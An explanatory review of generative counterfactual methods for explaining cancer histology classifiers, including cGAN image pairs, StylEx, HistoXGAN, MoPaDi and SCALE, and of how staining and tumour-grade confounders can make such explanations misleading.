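$$M_j = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{\text{other groups}}\Big[f(g_j=1)-f(g_j=0)\Big]$$

The interaction between groups j and k measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. It is an average over the 8 settings of the remaining three groups, where the first number in f is the setting of group j and the second that of group k:

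$$I_{jk} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{other groups}}\Big[f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)\Big]$$

An invented example with only two groups, one for follicles and one for nuclei, shows why this matters.

| | Nuclei *RAS*-like | Nuclei *BRAF*-like |
|---|---|---|
| Follicles *RAS*-like | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Follicles *BRAF*-like | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Switching only the follicles leaves the prediction at +0.8, as in B2, but switching them once the nuclei are *BRAF*-like lowers it from +0.4 to −0.7. Someone who changed one group at a time would miss this effect. The main effect of the follicles is the average of 0 and −1.1, or −0.55. The main effect of the nuclei is −0.95, and the interaction is −1.1. In this example, the follicles account for more than a third of the total change of −1.5.

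With 1,000 seeds, the full test would need 32,000 tiles, fewer than the 50,000 that Dolezal and colleagues generated to calculate each FID. Researchers could calculate the effects for every seed and report the average and the spread, since a group of layers might matter in tiles full of follicles but not in tiles of stroma. They should include seeds that are not concordant, because in strongly concordant thyroid seeds, switching all five groups must change the prediction by more than 1, so some group will always appear to have a large effect.

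The mixed tiles need a separate check because every training tile had a single label, so the discriminator never penalised an unrealistic combination of *BRAF*-like nuclei and *RAS*-like follicles. If the classifier gives an odd prediction for a mixed tile, it may be because the tile looks like nothing in its training data. Pathologists could review a random sample of the mixed tiles to see how many look unrealistic.

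Even a complete factorial test would show only which groups of layers affect the prediction, and a group usually controls several features. If layers 7 to 9 had the largest main effect across 1,000 seeds, clearer chromatin, pinker cytoplasm or both could be the cause. Separating their effects would require an edit that changes one feature without changing the other.

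## Why a convincing image pair can misstate what the classifier uses

In the layer-blending example, clearer chromatin and a pinker colour appeared together, so nobody could tell which had changed the prediction. Whole image pairs have the same problem. The generator learns from the slides' labels without any input from the classifier, so it learns to draw the differences between two kinds of tumour whether or not the classifier uses them.

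Dolezal and colleagues make two different claims about concordant pairs. They say that the pairs illustrate "histologic differences responsible for changes in classifier prediction", and also that they help identify which features are associated with each class. The second claim is about the tumours in the dataset, but the first is about the classifier, and the pairs alone are not enough evidence for it.

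### Three sets of features

Many features correlate with the label in the training slides. Some are effects of the tumour's biology, and others, such as a darker stain, happen to be more common in one class. The generator draws some of these features and the classifier uses some of them, but these need not be the same features.

The generator and the classifier are trained differently, so the synthetic images are likely to show differences between classes that the classifier doesn't use. The discriminator can penalise the generator for any difference between synthetic and real tiles of a class. If the slides of one class have clearer nuclei, more scar tissue and a pinker stain, the generator does best by reproducing all three, whereas the classifier only has to get the label right. Dolezal and colleagues trained the lung and breast classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with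 respect to the classifier's raw score is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. Once a classifier has learned from colour alone to give a tile a probability of 0.98 for the right class, that difference is only 0.02, and training does little to make it use the nuclei as well.

If the generator draws a feature that the classifier does not use, that feature will seem to explain the prediction when the images are compared. Conversely, mode dropping can cause the generator to omit a feature that the classifier uses.

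How the tiles were prepared could add to the mismatch. During the classifiers' training, the software compressed about half of the tiles to varying degrees and blurred about a tenth of them, which should make a classifier less sensitive to compression and blur. But the generator still had to reproduce how sharp the slides of each class were. If slightly blurred slides were more common in one class, its synthetic tiles would tend to be blurrier too, even if the classifier hardly responded to blur.

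Concordance doesn't resolve this, because it shows only that something in the pair moved the prediction, not what it was.

### Two classifiers and one pair of images

An invented example shows how far apart the pictures and the classifier can be. Suppose that switching the label from negative to positive changes three features of a synthetic tile: nuclear clearing, fibrosis and tint. Each is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and each rises from 0.2 in the first image to 0.8 in the second. Classifier A uses only the tint t, and Classifier B uses only the nuclear clearing n. Their probabilities for the positive class are

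$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4t-2)}}, \qquad p_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4n-2)}}$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the logit, the raw score before it is converted into a probability. For the first image, both classifiers have a logit of 4 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23. For the second, both have a logit of +1.2, which gives 0.77. Both classifiers therefore favour the correct class with a value of 0.77, just above the threshold of 0.75, so the pair is strongly concordant for both. A pathologist would see the same two pictures for either classifier and would probably mention the nuclear clearing first, which would correctly explain Classifier B but not Classifier A.

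The difference between the classifiers appears only when one feature changes without the others.

| Tile | Clearing | Fibrosis | Tint | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image of the pair | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Second image of the pair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First image, more tint | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| First image, more clearing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

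Any classifier whose three feature weights add up to 4 and whose constant is −2 would give the same two predictions for this pair, even if some of the weights are negative. For example, the logit of a Classifier C, 8t − 4n − 2, also goes from −1.2 to +1.2, although nuclear clearing counts against the positive class. This seed would be kept for all of these classifiers.

Looking at more pairs helps only if the features sometimes change separately. Suppose switching the label for 1,000 seeds increases the tint in 600 pairs and the clearing in 600, with both increasing in 450. Selecting pairs with classifier A leaves the 600 in which the tint increased. Of these, 450 (75%) also show more clearing, so pathologists reviewing them would report clearing as a theme.

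Comparing the kept pairs with the rejected ones, though a sensible check, would also mislead in this example. Clearing increases in only 150 of the 400 rejected pairs (37.5%), so Classifier A appears to use clearing. But in those 150 pairs, clearing increases without any change in tint, and Classifier A gives both images the same prediction, so clearing alone has no effect on it. In the study by Dolezal and colleagues, the pathologists reviewed only strongly concordant pairs, so they would not have seen pairs like these.

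### Traces of the hospital

In collections of slides from many hospitals, tint can easily go along with a diagnosis, which makes a classifier like A more than a minor worry. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*. They studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer from TCGA, the source of the training slides for the lung, breast and thyroid models. Several of the same researchers also wrote the paper on synthetic tissue, published two years later.

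Howard and colleagues trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across cancer types. A network given only clinical characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences in such characteristics between the hospitals' patients can't explain most of the result. Stain normalisation made the hospitals harder to recognise, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type and normalisation method. Normalisation adjusts colours but hardly reduced the slides' differences in texture (how light and dark pixels are arranged next to one another), which may be part of the reason.

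Recognising the hospital helps a classifier only if the label is more common at some hospitals than at others. Oestrogen receptor status in the breast slides and human papillomavirus status in the head and neck slides both varied significantly between hospitals.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of cross-validation for networks trained to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from the same hospital could be in both the training and the test data. In preserved-site cross-validation, all slides from a hospital stayed together, so the networks were always tested on hospitals they hadn't learned from. Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 became harder to predict, and 20 were no longer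 significantly detectable.

Something other than staining may explain part of this decline. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mutations were rare, so the results for those mutations could have changed by chance. They also note that separating the data by hospital can hide a real biological association that exists at only one hospital.

The clearest case was genetic ancestry in breast cancer. The AUROC for predicting it was 0.798 when the training and test data came from the same hospitals, but 0.507, close to chance, when they came from different ones. The networks had evidently relied on signs of the hospital. Ancestry is also associated with real differences in breast tumours, such as the higher tumour grade that Howard and colleagues cite among African American patients.

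If the cGAN method were applied to that ancestry classifier, a generator trained on the same slides could learn both the hospitals' staining and the difference in grade, and many pairs might be concordant. Pathologists who know the literature would recognise the higher grade and might conclude that the classifier had learned it. But the classifier did no better than chance at new hospitals, which suggests that grade contributed little to its predictions.

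Howard and colleagues also tested what happens when an artificial stain difference competes with a real biological one. They used breast slides from a single hospital and trained networks to pick out 23 target slides from 69. In some runs, more of the target slides came from receptor-negative tumours, while all the other slides were receptor-positive. In some, they also raised the hue, saturation and brightness of the target slides by up to 5%.

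Without the colour change, the networks did better as the share of receptor-negative target slides rose. This steady improvement disappeared as more of the target slides had the colour change. When all of them did, the AUROC reached 1.00, and even the most effective normalisation lowered it only to 0.934. The experiment was small, but it shows a network using an easy technical difference when a biological one was also available.

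The breast classifier of Dolezal and colleagues doesn't need to recognise the hospital to predict oestrogen receptor status well. Its AUROC of 0.87 came from cross-validation that kept hospitals apart, and Howard and colleagues found that predictions of this status were among those that worsened only slightly under such splits. But Dolezal and colleagues trained the final classifier, like the generator, on all the TCGA slides together, so it could still use signs of the hospital where they help. Preserved-site cross-validation gives a fairer estimate of accuracy but doesn't prevent this.

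It is less clear whether the lung classifier uses the orange tint in some squamous images. The adenocarcinoma and squamous slides came from two separate TCGA projects, so the mix of hospitals may have differed between the classes. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98 on slides from another collection, so it is unlikely to rely mainly on tint unless that collection has the same colour difference. It might still use tint in tiles without tumour, and the puzzling lung pairs showed such tiles.

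### Confounders that look like pathology

Tint, blur and compression are technical confounders, since they come from how laboratories prepare and scan slides. Tumour grade, growth pattern or a second mutation can be biological confounders. A pathologist may well notice an orange tint and suspect a fault, but won't suspect one from high-grade nuclei in receptor-negative tissue, because such tumours often have a higher grade. Stain normalisation doesn't remove biological confounders. Testing at another hospital often doesn't reveal them either, because the association may be just as strong there.

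For example, researchers trained various networks on 221 slides from patients with lung adenocarcinoma to distinguish tumours with a mutation in the gene *KRAS* from tumours with one in *EGFR*. The networks did better than chance by recognising the tumour's histologic subtype, which correlates with the mutation. They failed on microdissected tissue, which researchers cut out of a slice under the microscope.

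Image pairs for such a network would probably show two histologic subtypes. They would explain the network faithfully, because it uses the subtype, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they show what a *KRAS* mutation itself does to the tissue. Pairs for the ancestry classifier, by contrast, could misrepresent the network.

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) looked for biological confounders on a larger scale in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. They analysed data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first determined which biomarkers occurred together more or less often than expected by chance. They then measured how accurately networks trained to predict one biomarker did so within groups of patients who had the same status for a related biomarker, the same tumour grade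 or a similar number of mutations. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study gives many of the details.

Some simple arithmetic shows why it helps to divide patients in this way. Suppose that 75% of receptor-negative breast tumours have a high grade, compared with 25% of receptor-positive ones. A classifier that recognises only high grade would then reach an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 0.75 - 0.25}{2} = 0.75$$

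for receptor status. Among high-grade tumours alone, it would give every tumour the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The same would be true among low-grade tumours.

The figure of 0.75 is plausible. *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a University of Warwick press release about the study, reports that tumour grade alone gave an accuracy of around 75% on certain tasks, compared with just over 80% for the networks.

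Dawood and colleagues predicted oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer with an AUROC of 0.85 among White patients, but 0.66 among those with grade 1 tumours. The drop suggests that much of the apparent accuracy for receptor status comes from features that vary with grade. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers trained a separate model for each grade, which left each model fewer patients to learn from. An AUROC of 0.66 is also still above chance, so the model had learned something besides differences between grades.

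This makes it more likely that the breast classifier of Dolezal and colleagues also relies partly on grade, one of the differences their pathologists saw in the image pairs. A classifier can pass a check for hospital differences and still rely on grade. Keeping hospitals apart hardly affected the prediction of receptor status, but dividing patients by grade did.

In colorectal cancer, tumours with microsatellite instability often carry the V600E mutation in *BRAF*. Dawood and colleagues found that networks predicting either biomarker were considerably less accurate among patients who all had the same status for the other. The distinction matters for treatment because microsatellite instability predicts a response to certain immunotherapies, while doctors treat tumours with the *BRAF* mutation with drugs that target it. Image pairs for the two biomarkers might show similar tissue, and a pathologist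 could find both sets convincing.

An association can also change between groups of patients. In endometrial cancer, networks trained on TCGA slides to predict *TP53* mutations had an AUROC among high-grade tumours of 0.70 in TCGA but only 0.36 in CPTAC, the collection that Dolezal and colleagues used to test their lung and breast classifiers. Dawood and colleagues attribute the decline to a difference in how *TP53* mutations relate to grade, since these mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less so in CPTAC.

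That explanation is probably incomplete. A network that used only grade would score 0.5 among tumours of the same grade. A score of 0.36 means that the network tended to give lower outputs for tumours with the mutation than for those without it. Some other feature's relationship with the mutation must therefore have changed, unless the result is due to small numbers.

Reviewers for Nature Biomedical Engineering raised two objections that would also limit what the study implies for image pairs. One was that the results might hold only for the kinds of network the researchers had chosen. Dawood and colleagues responded by training more models on features from TITAN, a large general-purpose network for tissue slides, which had been trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. Some models predicted a single biomarker and others several at once. For *TP53* in endometrial cancer, the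 AUROCs were as follows.

| Model using TITAN features | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Accuracy fell among high-grade tumours here too, so the problem isn't confined to the original networks. But moving to CPTAC lowered the AUROC more than restricting the analysis to high-grade tumours did. Technical differences between the two collections could explain part of that larger drop, but these figures don't separate their effect from that of biological differences.

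The other objection was that differences between patient populations might explain the results better than the tumours' biology. Dawood and colleagues therefore repeated the breast analysis among the 717 White patients. Accuracy still declined within grades, so race is an unlikely explanation, but other differences between patients could contribute.

In all these comparisons, even an ideal classifier would lose some accuracy within a single grade, because grade helps predict receptor status but doesn't vary there. A network whose accuracy drops in this way may therefore still have learned something specific to the biomarker. The drop does show that the overall AUROC can't distinguish such a network from one that has learned nothing specific to it, and image pairs don't distinguish them either.

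### The replies in the method's defence

Dolezal and colleagues anticipated some of these concerns by claiming insight only into the dataset, not into individual predictions. This describes the method's scope fairly, but it doesn't resolve the problem of features the classifier doesn't use. Classifier A uses tint on every tile, so an explanation based on nuclear clearing is as wrong for the whole dataset as for a single tile.

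The reply works better if the aim is only to learn which features are associated with each class. The pairs then describe the slides, and the classifier filters out uninformative tiles. For that purpose, it helps that different thyroid classifiers select largely the same seeds. But this overlap is a weakness when explaining one particular classifier, because the images would change little if another classifier of similar accuracy replaced it, even one that used different features.

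Dolezal and colleagues suggest using the images to generate hypotheses about how a molecular state affects a tumour's appearance, but a biological confounder can mislead researchers here too. If receptor-negative tumours in the dataset have a higher grade, the pairs will tend to show high-grade tissue, and a researcher might attribute all of that appearance to the missing receptor. The hypothesis would still be worth testing, for example by comparing receptor-negative and receptor-positive tumours of the same grade.

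Dolezal and colleagues also argue that it can help if the generator learns the biases in its training slides, because the images may then reveal confounders such as differences in stain or colour. The lung pairs support this argument. Someone who notices the orange tint, which a list of AUROCs would not show, can check the real slides to see whether it is more common in squamous tumours.

The tint is evidence about the generator's training slides. If the classifier does not use it, as with Classifier B in the example, dismissing the classifier because of the tint would be a mistake.

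A lack of visible bias in the synthetic images is even weaker evidence that the classifier is unbiased. In Howard and colleagues' study, slides from different hospitals still differed in texture after normalisation, and a pathologist might not notice such differences in a synthetic tile. A biological confounder may be visible, but pathologists are likely to report it as confirmation that the classifier uses the right features. The method is therefore most likely to expose a confounder that is easy to see and obviously out of place.

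Researchers can also combine synthetic images with other explanations, such as saliency maps, to rule out some possibilities. Dolezal and colleagues expect class and layer blending to enrich explanations obtained in other ways. If a reliable saliency map consistently marked nuclei and left the scar tissue blank, nuclear clearing would become a better candidate than fibrosis for the feature the classifier uses. The map would be less helpful for separating clearing from tint, because both change the pixels inside the nucleus.

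Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when pathologists judge all of them against the same expectations. A map that highlights nuclei and an image pair that shows clearer chromatin will seem to confirm each other, even if the classifier responds to the colour of those nuclei. Dolezal and colleagues expect the combination to "support biological plausibility", which is a reasonable goal but differs from faithfulness. Telling Classifier A from Classifier B requires changing the tint and the chromatin clearing separately, or using a generator trained using the classifier's predictions.

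## Generators that are steered by the classifier itself

The cGAN of Dolezal and colleagues learns from slides and labels, and the classifier only filters the finished pairs. In other methods, the classifier's output influences the images the generator produces. Such a method could in principle distinguish a classifier that uses tint from one that uses nuclear clearing, even if both features change whenever the label does.

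### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx, which Google researchers presented in *Explaining in Style* (2021), makes the classifier part of the generator's training. The researchers argue that an ordinary GAN may leave out the details a classifier depends on. For example, a GAN trained on photographs of retinas won't necessarily draw the signs of a particular disease, and if it leaves them out, its images can't explain a classifier for that disease.

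StylEx keeps the StyleGAN2 generator and adds an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector w. For each training image x, the encoder computes w, the software joins it to the classifier's output C(x), and the generator redraws the image from the two. Call the redrawn image x′. The training losses penalise the generator if x′ looks unrealistic, if it differs from x, or if the classifier gives it a different prediction. The penalty for a different prediction is the classifier loss,

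$$L_{cls} = \sum_k C_k(x')\,\log\frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)}$$

where C_k is the predicted probability of class k. Suppose that a classifier gives the original retina a probability of 0.9 for disease. If it gives the redrawn one 0.85, the loss is only 0.01. If the generator leaves out the lesions and the probability falls to 0.5, the loss is 0.51. This discourages the generator from dropping rare features, as long as the classifier uses them.

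After training, a search procedure called AttFind looks for numbers in StyleGAN2's style vectors that affect the classifier. It raises and lowers each number in turn, redraws a set of images and records how the classifier's logit for the target class changes. It keeps the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the images for which changing that number had a large effect, and repeats the search on the remaining images. To explain a single image, the software can add changes one at a time until the prediction flips.

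This is much finer than layer blending, which switches several layers at once. For Classifier A from the earlier example, which uses only tint, AttFind should select a number that controls tint, not one that controls nuclear clearing, so a pathologist would see only the tint change.

That works only if the generator controls the two features with different numbers. If tint and clearing nearly always occur together in the slides, training does little to separate them, and one number may change both. Averaging can also hide a feature. If raising a number adds 2 to the logit in half of the images and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and AttFind does not select it.

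The classifier loss also creates a new risk. The generator can lower this loss by drawing the lesions properly, but it might also do so by adding a faint pattern that happens to change the prediction. If the discriminator does not detect the pattern, it will not penalise it, and a viewer might attribute the prediction to a visible change that had no effect.

The StylEx paper tests its system on images of animals, faces, leaves and retinas, but not on tissue slides. The system found recognisable features, such as pointed or dropped ears for a classifier of cats and dogs. The paper stresses that the aim is to explain what a classifier has learned, not the true label. The drawback is that each new classifier needs its own generator.

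### HistoXGAN: drawing tissue from a feature vector

Howard, Hieromnimon and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial networks accurately reconstruct pan-cancer histology*, avoided this drawback with HistoXGAN, a single generator for 29 types of cancer. They trained it on 5.7 million tiles from 8,120 TCGA cases. The team includes Dolezal and several other researchers from the earlier study of hospital signatures.

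HistoXGAN relies on a feature extractor, a network that has learned from large numbers of unlabelled tissue images to summarise a tile as a vector. This vector replaces the random seed. With E for the feature extractor, the generator's loss for a real tile x is

$$L_G = \log\big(1+e^{-D(G(E(x)))}\big) + 100\cdot\mathrm{MAE}\big(E(x),\,E(G(E(x)))\big)$$

where MAE is the mean absolute difference between two vectors. The first term rewards realism, as in any StyleGAN2. The second requires the drawn tile to have nearly the same features as the real one. Neither term compares pixels, so the nuclei and glands can end up in different places. HistoXGAN therefore draws a new tile with similar content and doesn't edit the original.

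The team tried three feature extractors and compared HistoXGAN with three other ways of finding a tile's place in a GAN's internal space. Four pathologists chose the most similar of the four redrawn versions for each of eight real tiles.

| Feature extractor | Error on TCGA (training data) | Error on CPTAC (external data) | Lower than next best method by | HistoXGAN preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
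| CTransPath | 0.034 | 0.038 | 22% | 24 of 32 choices |
| RetCCL | 0.010 | 0.011 | 17% | 27 of 32 choices |
| UNI | 0.689 | 0.731 | 28% | 31 of 32 choices |

The extractors use different scales, so the errors in different rows aren't comparable. For breast cancer, Howard and colleagues report a mean difference of 0.074 between tiles from the same tumour, apparently on the CTransPath scale. On that scale, a redrawn tile is about half as far from its original as another tile from the same tumour. The pathologists chose HistoXGAN much more often than the 8 times in 32 expected from guessing, but this shows only that it did better than the other generators on eight tiles.

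In a more demanding check, the researchers trained ordinary image classifiers, which don't rely on the same feature extractor, to recognise high-grade tumours. They then compared the classifiers' predictions, averaged for each patient, between the real tiles and the redrawn versions.

| External test set | Patients | Correlation of predictions | AUROC, real tiles | AUROC, redrawn tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
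| Breast | 100 | 0.52 | not available | not available |
| Uterus | 99 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Head and neck | 107 | 0.84 | not available | not available |
| Pancreas | 139 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Three of the correlations are high, but the correlation of 0.52 for breast tiles means that predictions for the real tiles account for only about a quarter of the variation in predictions for the redrawn ones. Even when the correlation is high, predictions can be notably less accurate on redrawn tiles. Among 820 breast cancers from the University of Chicago, predictions of the lobular subtype had a correlation of 0.94, but the AUROC fell from 0.88 on real tiles to 0.79 on redrawn ones.

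### Following the classifier's gradient

The classifier has no part in HistoXGAN's training. It comes in afterwards, when the software uses it to change the feature vector v. The generator draws a tile from v, the classifier M computes its prediction for the tile, and the software calculates how a small change in each number of v would affect that prediction. It then shifts v in the direction that reduces

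$$L(v) = \big|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(M(G(v))\big) - \text{target}\,\big|$$

and repeats the process. The result is a sequence of tiles with steadily rising or falling predictions. The direction of change comes from the classifier, so a feature that the classifier ignores has no direct influence on it. Such a feature can still change as a side effect, if the generator usually draws it together with one the classifier uses.

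Howard and colleagues applied this approach to two molecular classifiers for breast cancer, one for mutations in the gene *PIK3CA* and one for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a fault in DNA repair. Four breast pathologists reviewed 22 sequences and recorded how often each feature changed, which the pathologists in the 2023 study had not done. As the *PIK3CA* prediction rose, the cytoplasm became pinker in 68% of the sequences and tubules became more common in 36%. As the HRD prediction rose, nucleoli became prominent in 59% and lymphocytes increased in 54%.

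The researchers calculate that finding the strongest of these associations by ordinary means would require annotating 200 to 400 slides, whereas the pathologists saw them in 22 sequences. This comparison is too favourable, because the classifiers had already been trained on data from more than 800 patients, and the 22 sequences repeatedly show the same two classifiers' associations rather than independent observations of tumours. The *PIK3CA* classifier also had an AUROC of only 0.61, so its images could faithfully explain a classifier that predicts the mutation poorly. However, Howard and colleagues checked the features against existing slide annotations and found generally consistent results.

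Their findings on staining are stronger. The team trained classifiers to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide, calculated the gradients for many slides and separated them into independent directions of change. In breast cancer, one direction accounted for 69% of the difference between the gradients, and moving tiles along it mainly changed their staining. For a grade classifier, no direction accounted for more than 20%. Averaged over several cancers, one colour-related direction explained 54% of the hospital predictions. It still explained 37% after Reinhard normalisation, but with the colours reversed, probably because the normalisation had overcorrected.

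The study also suggests a cause for the orange tint in some of Dolezal and colleagues' synthetic squamous tumours. In HistoXGAN, moving from lung adenocarcinoma to squamous carcinoma also changed the staining, but the change nearly disappeared when the researchers calculated the direction from a single hospital's slides. The tint therefore probably comes from differences between the hospitals in TCGA. Recolouring real tiles to match the adenocarcinoma image raised the team's lung classifier's prediction of adenocarcinoma, and recolouring them to match the squamous image lowered it. This shows that the classifier responded to colour, though it wasn't the one from the 2023 study.

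Nobody could have learned this from the generated images alone. For grade, subtype and gene expression, Howard and colleagues calculated the direction from the labels, using a simple statistical model of the feature vectors rather than a classifier's gradient. Like the cGAN pairs, these images therefore show what is associated with a label, which may differ from what a classifier uses. The researchers acknowledge that staining differences in the dataset will reappear in HistoXGAN's images and could lead to false conclusions.

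### Tissue that HistoXGAN draws badly

Mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus, are rare in TCGA, and HistoXGAN reproduced them less accurately. The CTransPath error was 0.041 to 0.043 for mucinous breast, lung and colorectal tumours in CPTAC. It reached 0.057 for mucinous breast tumours from the University of Chicago, partly because one slide was out of focus. In the images generated from the sharp slide, the mucus was recognisable but less uniform than in the real tissue. This could be a problem when explaining a classifier of microsatellite instability, which might use abundant mucus as a sign.

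HistoXGAN failed completely on acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. The error was 0.066, and the images contained star-shaped cytoplasm and stroma like that of a solid tumour. The generator had been trained only on solid tumours and similar tissue, so it reproduced features of those tissues.

A third case shows that average error can be a poor measure of what a model fails to reproduce. A version trained only on squamous lung tumours failed to reproduce some of the glands in adenocarcinomas, but its average error on the external data was 0.041, close to the full model's 0.038.

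### MoPaDi: editing real tiles

A HistoXGAN sequence starts with a redrawn tile, which may already have lost something the classifier uses. MoPaDi, developed by Žigutytė and colleagues, starts from the real tile and uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. An encoder summarises the tile in a vector z of 512 numbers. To keep the detail that z leaves out, the software runs the denoising process backwards and stores the resulting noise image, x_T. The model can then reconstruct the tile almost exactly from z and x_T.

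To edit the tile, the software changes z and leaves x_T alone:

$$\hat z = z + 512\,\alpha\,d, \qquad \hat x = D(x_T, \hat z)$$

Here D is the diffusion model, d is the direction that raises the classifier's logit for the target class, and α is the strength of the edit. For labels that apply to a whole patient, the classifier uses multiple-instance learning, taking the vectors of many tiles and learning how much weight to give each. In that case, d is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to one tile's vector. The researchers edited the five tiles on each slide that contributed most to the prediction.

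MoPaDi edits each tile at a fixed series of strengths rather than continuing until the prediction flips. The team chose the series for each dataset so that most tiles would flip by the end, but some never do. Including these tiles is useful because a set of only successful edits would hide how often the method fails.

The 2024 preprint had "mechanistic explainability" in its title, but the researchers dropped the phrase for the version in *Cancer Research*. That was a sensible correction, because the edits show which changes in a tile affect the prediction but not how the network calculates it.

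MoPaDi's advantage over cGAN pairs is that it explains predictions for real tissue. Its main limitation is that the classifier must use features from MoPaDi's own encoder. Sharing these features narrows the gap between what the generator draws and what the classifier uses. But a hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it with one built on MoPaDi's encoder, and the edits would explain the replacement, not the original classifier.

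In *DiffExplainer*, Fang, Wu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training a small student model to imitate an existing classifier for lung scans. The student guides the edit, and the original classifier then scores the edited image. The two models agreed on about 96% of cases, though they could still use different features.

Reconstruction isn't perfect either. MoPaDi's unedited reconstructions of breast tiles scored 0.966 on a measure of structural similarity to the originals, where 1 is identical. But the similarity was only 0.805 between feature vectors from UNI2, a large general-purpose network for tissue. Another classifier might therefore respond differently to the reconstruction than to the original, even before any edit. The edited tile should be compared with both its unedited reconstruction and the original.

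### Separating stain from structure

Žigutytė and colleagues did not normalise the staining of their TCGA slides, because they wanted to see how much it influenced the classifier. For each edited tile, they made two hybrids. One combined the structure of the original with the colours of the edited tile, and the other did the reverse. If s is the classifier's logit, the share of the change due to staining is

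$$\varphi_{\text{style}} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(s(x_{\text{style}})-s(x)\big)+\big(s(x_{\text{cf}})-s(x_{\text{morph}})\big)\Big]$$

where x is the original, x_cf the fully edited tile, x_style the hybrid with new colours and x_morph the hybrid with new structure. The formula averages the effect of changing the colours before and after changing the structure. Whatever remains of the total change is the share due to structure.

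This calculation would distinguish the two invented classifiers from the earlier example. Both classifiers' logits rise from −1.2 to +1.2 across the pair. For Classifier A, which uses only tint, changing the colours alone also gives +1.2, and changing the structure alone leaves the logit at −1.2, so the staining share is the whole 2.4. For Classifier B, which uses only nuclear clearing, the staining share is zero.

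The team applied the calculation to microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, where the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.73 in cross-validation. They concluded that changes in structure caused most of the shift in its predictions. This is better evidence about a classifier than a pathologist's approval of an image pair, but "structure" here means everything that recolouring leaves unchanged, including blur, compression and fine texture, which can also reveal the hospital. The calculation also can't distinguish clearing from fibrosis, and the researchers describe it as approximate because recolouring doesn't separate stain and structure perfectly.

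They also measured whether edited colorectal tiles had realistic numbers of each cell type. When MoPaDi turned normal tissue into tumour, the share of epithelial cells was 1.57 percentage points higher than in real tumour, and the share of connective tissue cells was 1.27 points lower. The researchers take this as a sign that MoPaDi had captured the abundance of epithelial cells as a distinguishing feature. It could also mean that the edits exaggerate that feature, which would be unsurprising because they push images towards a higher prediction.

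The team also scored the edited colorectal tiles with three independent classifiers built on other feature extractors. Agreement would show that the edits add features that generally go with the target class, but not that the original classifier relies on them for the right reasons. Disagreement wouldn't prove an edit unfaithful, because if the original classifier used a quirk that the others don't use, a faithful edit would change its prediction but not theirs.

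### SCALE: editing across a whole slide

MoPaDi and other generative methods, such as the StyleGAN2-based one by Muñoz, Pezoa and Gutierrez (2026), edit each tile separately. But a slide-level prediction can depend on tissue spread over thousands of tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) extended editing to large regions and whole slides.

SCALE begins with UNI2-h, a version of UNI2 that describes each tile with 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector so that only a few of many possible entries are active, turns these into 12,288 candidate concepts. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 141 million tiles from 32 TCGA collections. They then made a prototype for each concept by averaging the ten tiles that activated it most strongly. A prototype might represent keratin or well-formed glands, for example.

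To change a slide's prediction from HPV-positive to HPV-negative, the software picks the concept whose average activation differs most between the two classes, giving more weight to tiles with high classifier attention. It then moves the vectors of the highest-attention tiles towards that concept's prototype. A diffusion model draws new tiles from the altered vectors, using overlapping windows to avoid visible seams. UNI2-h converts the new tiles back into vectors, and the classifier classifies the slide again.

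With the default settings, the move towards the prototype is small. If x is a tile's original vector and P the vector of the prototype, the edited vector is approximately

$$x' \approx 0.91\,x + 0.09\,P$$

In the published images, regular colonic glands become crowded and irregular. Some of this change may come from what the diffusion model has learned to associate with a slightly more tumour-like vector.

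Qin and colleagues tested nine directions of change on 134 slides from 101 cases. They edited a growing share of the tissue and recorded the average predicted probability of the target class.

| Direction | Share of tissue edited | Probability of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, growth pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | close to 1 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | close to 1 |
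| Breast, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | close to 1 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

Changing prostate patterns 1–3 to pattern 4 or 5 needed more editing than changing pattern 4 to 5. In the HPV-negative slides, the probability of HPV-positive passed 0.5 only after the software had edited half of the tissue. The classifier may depend on some sign of HPV that the chosen concept doesn't include.

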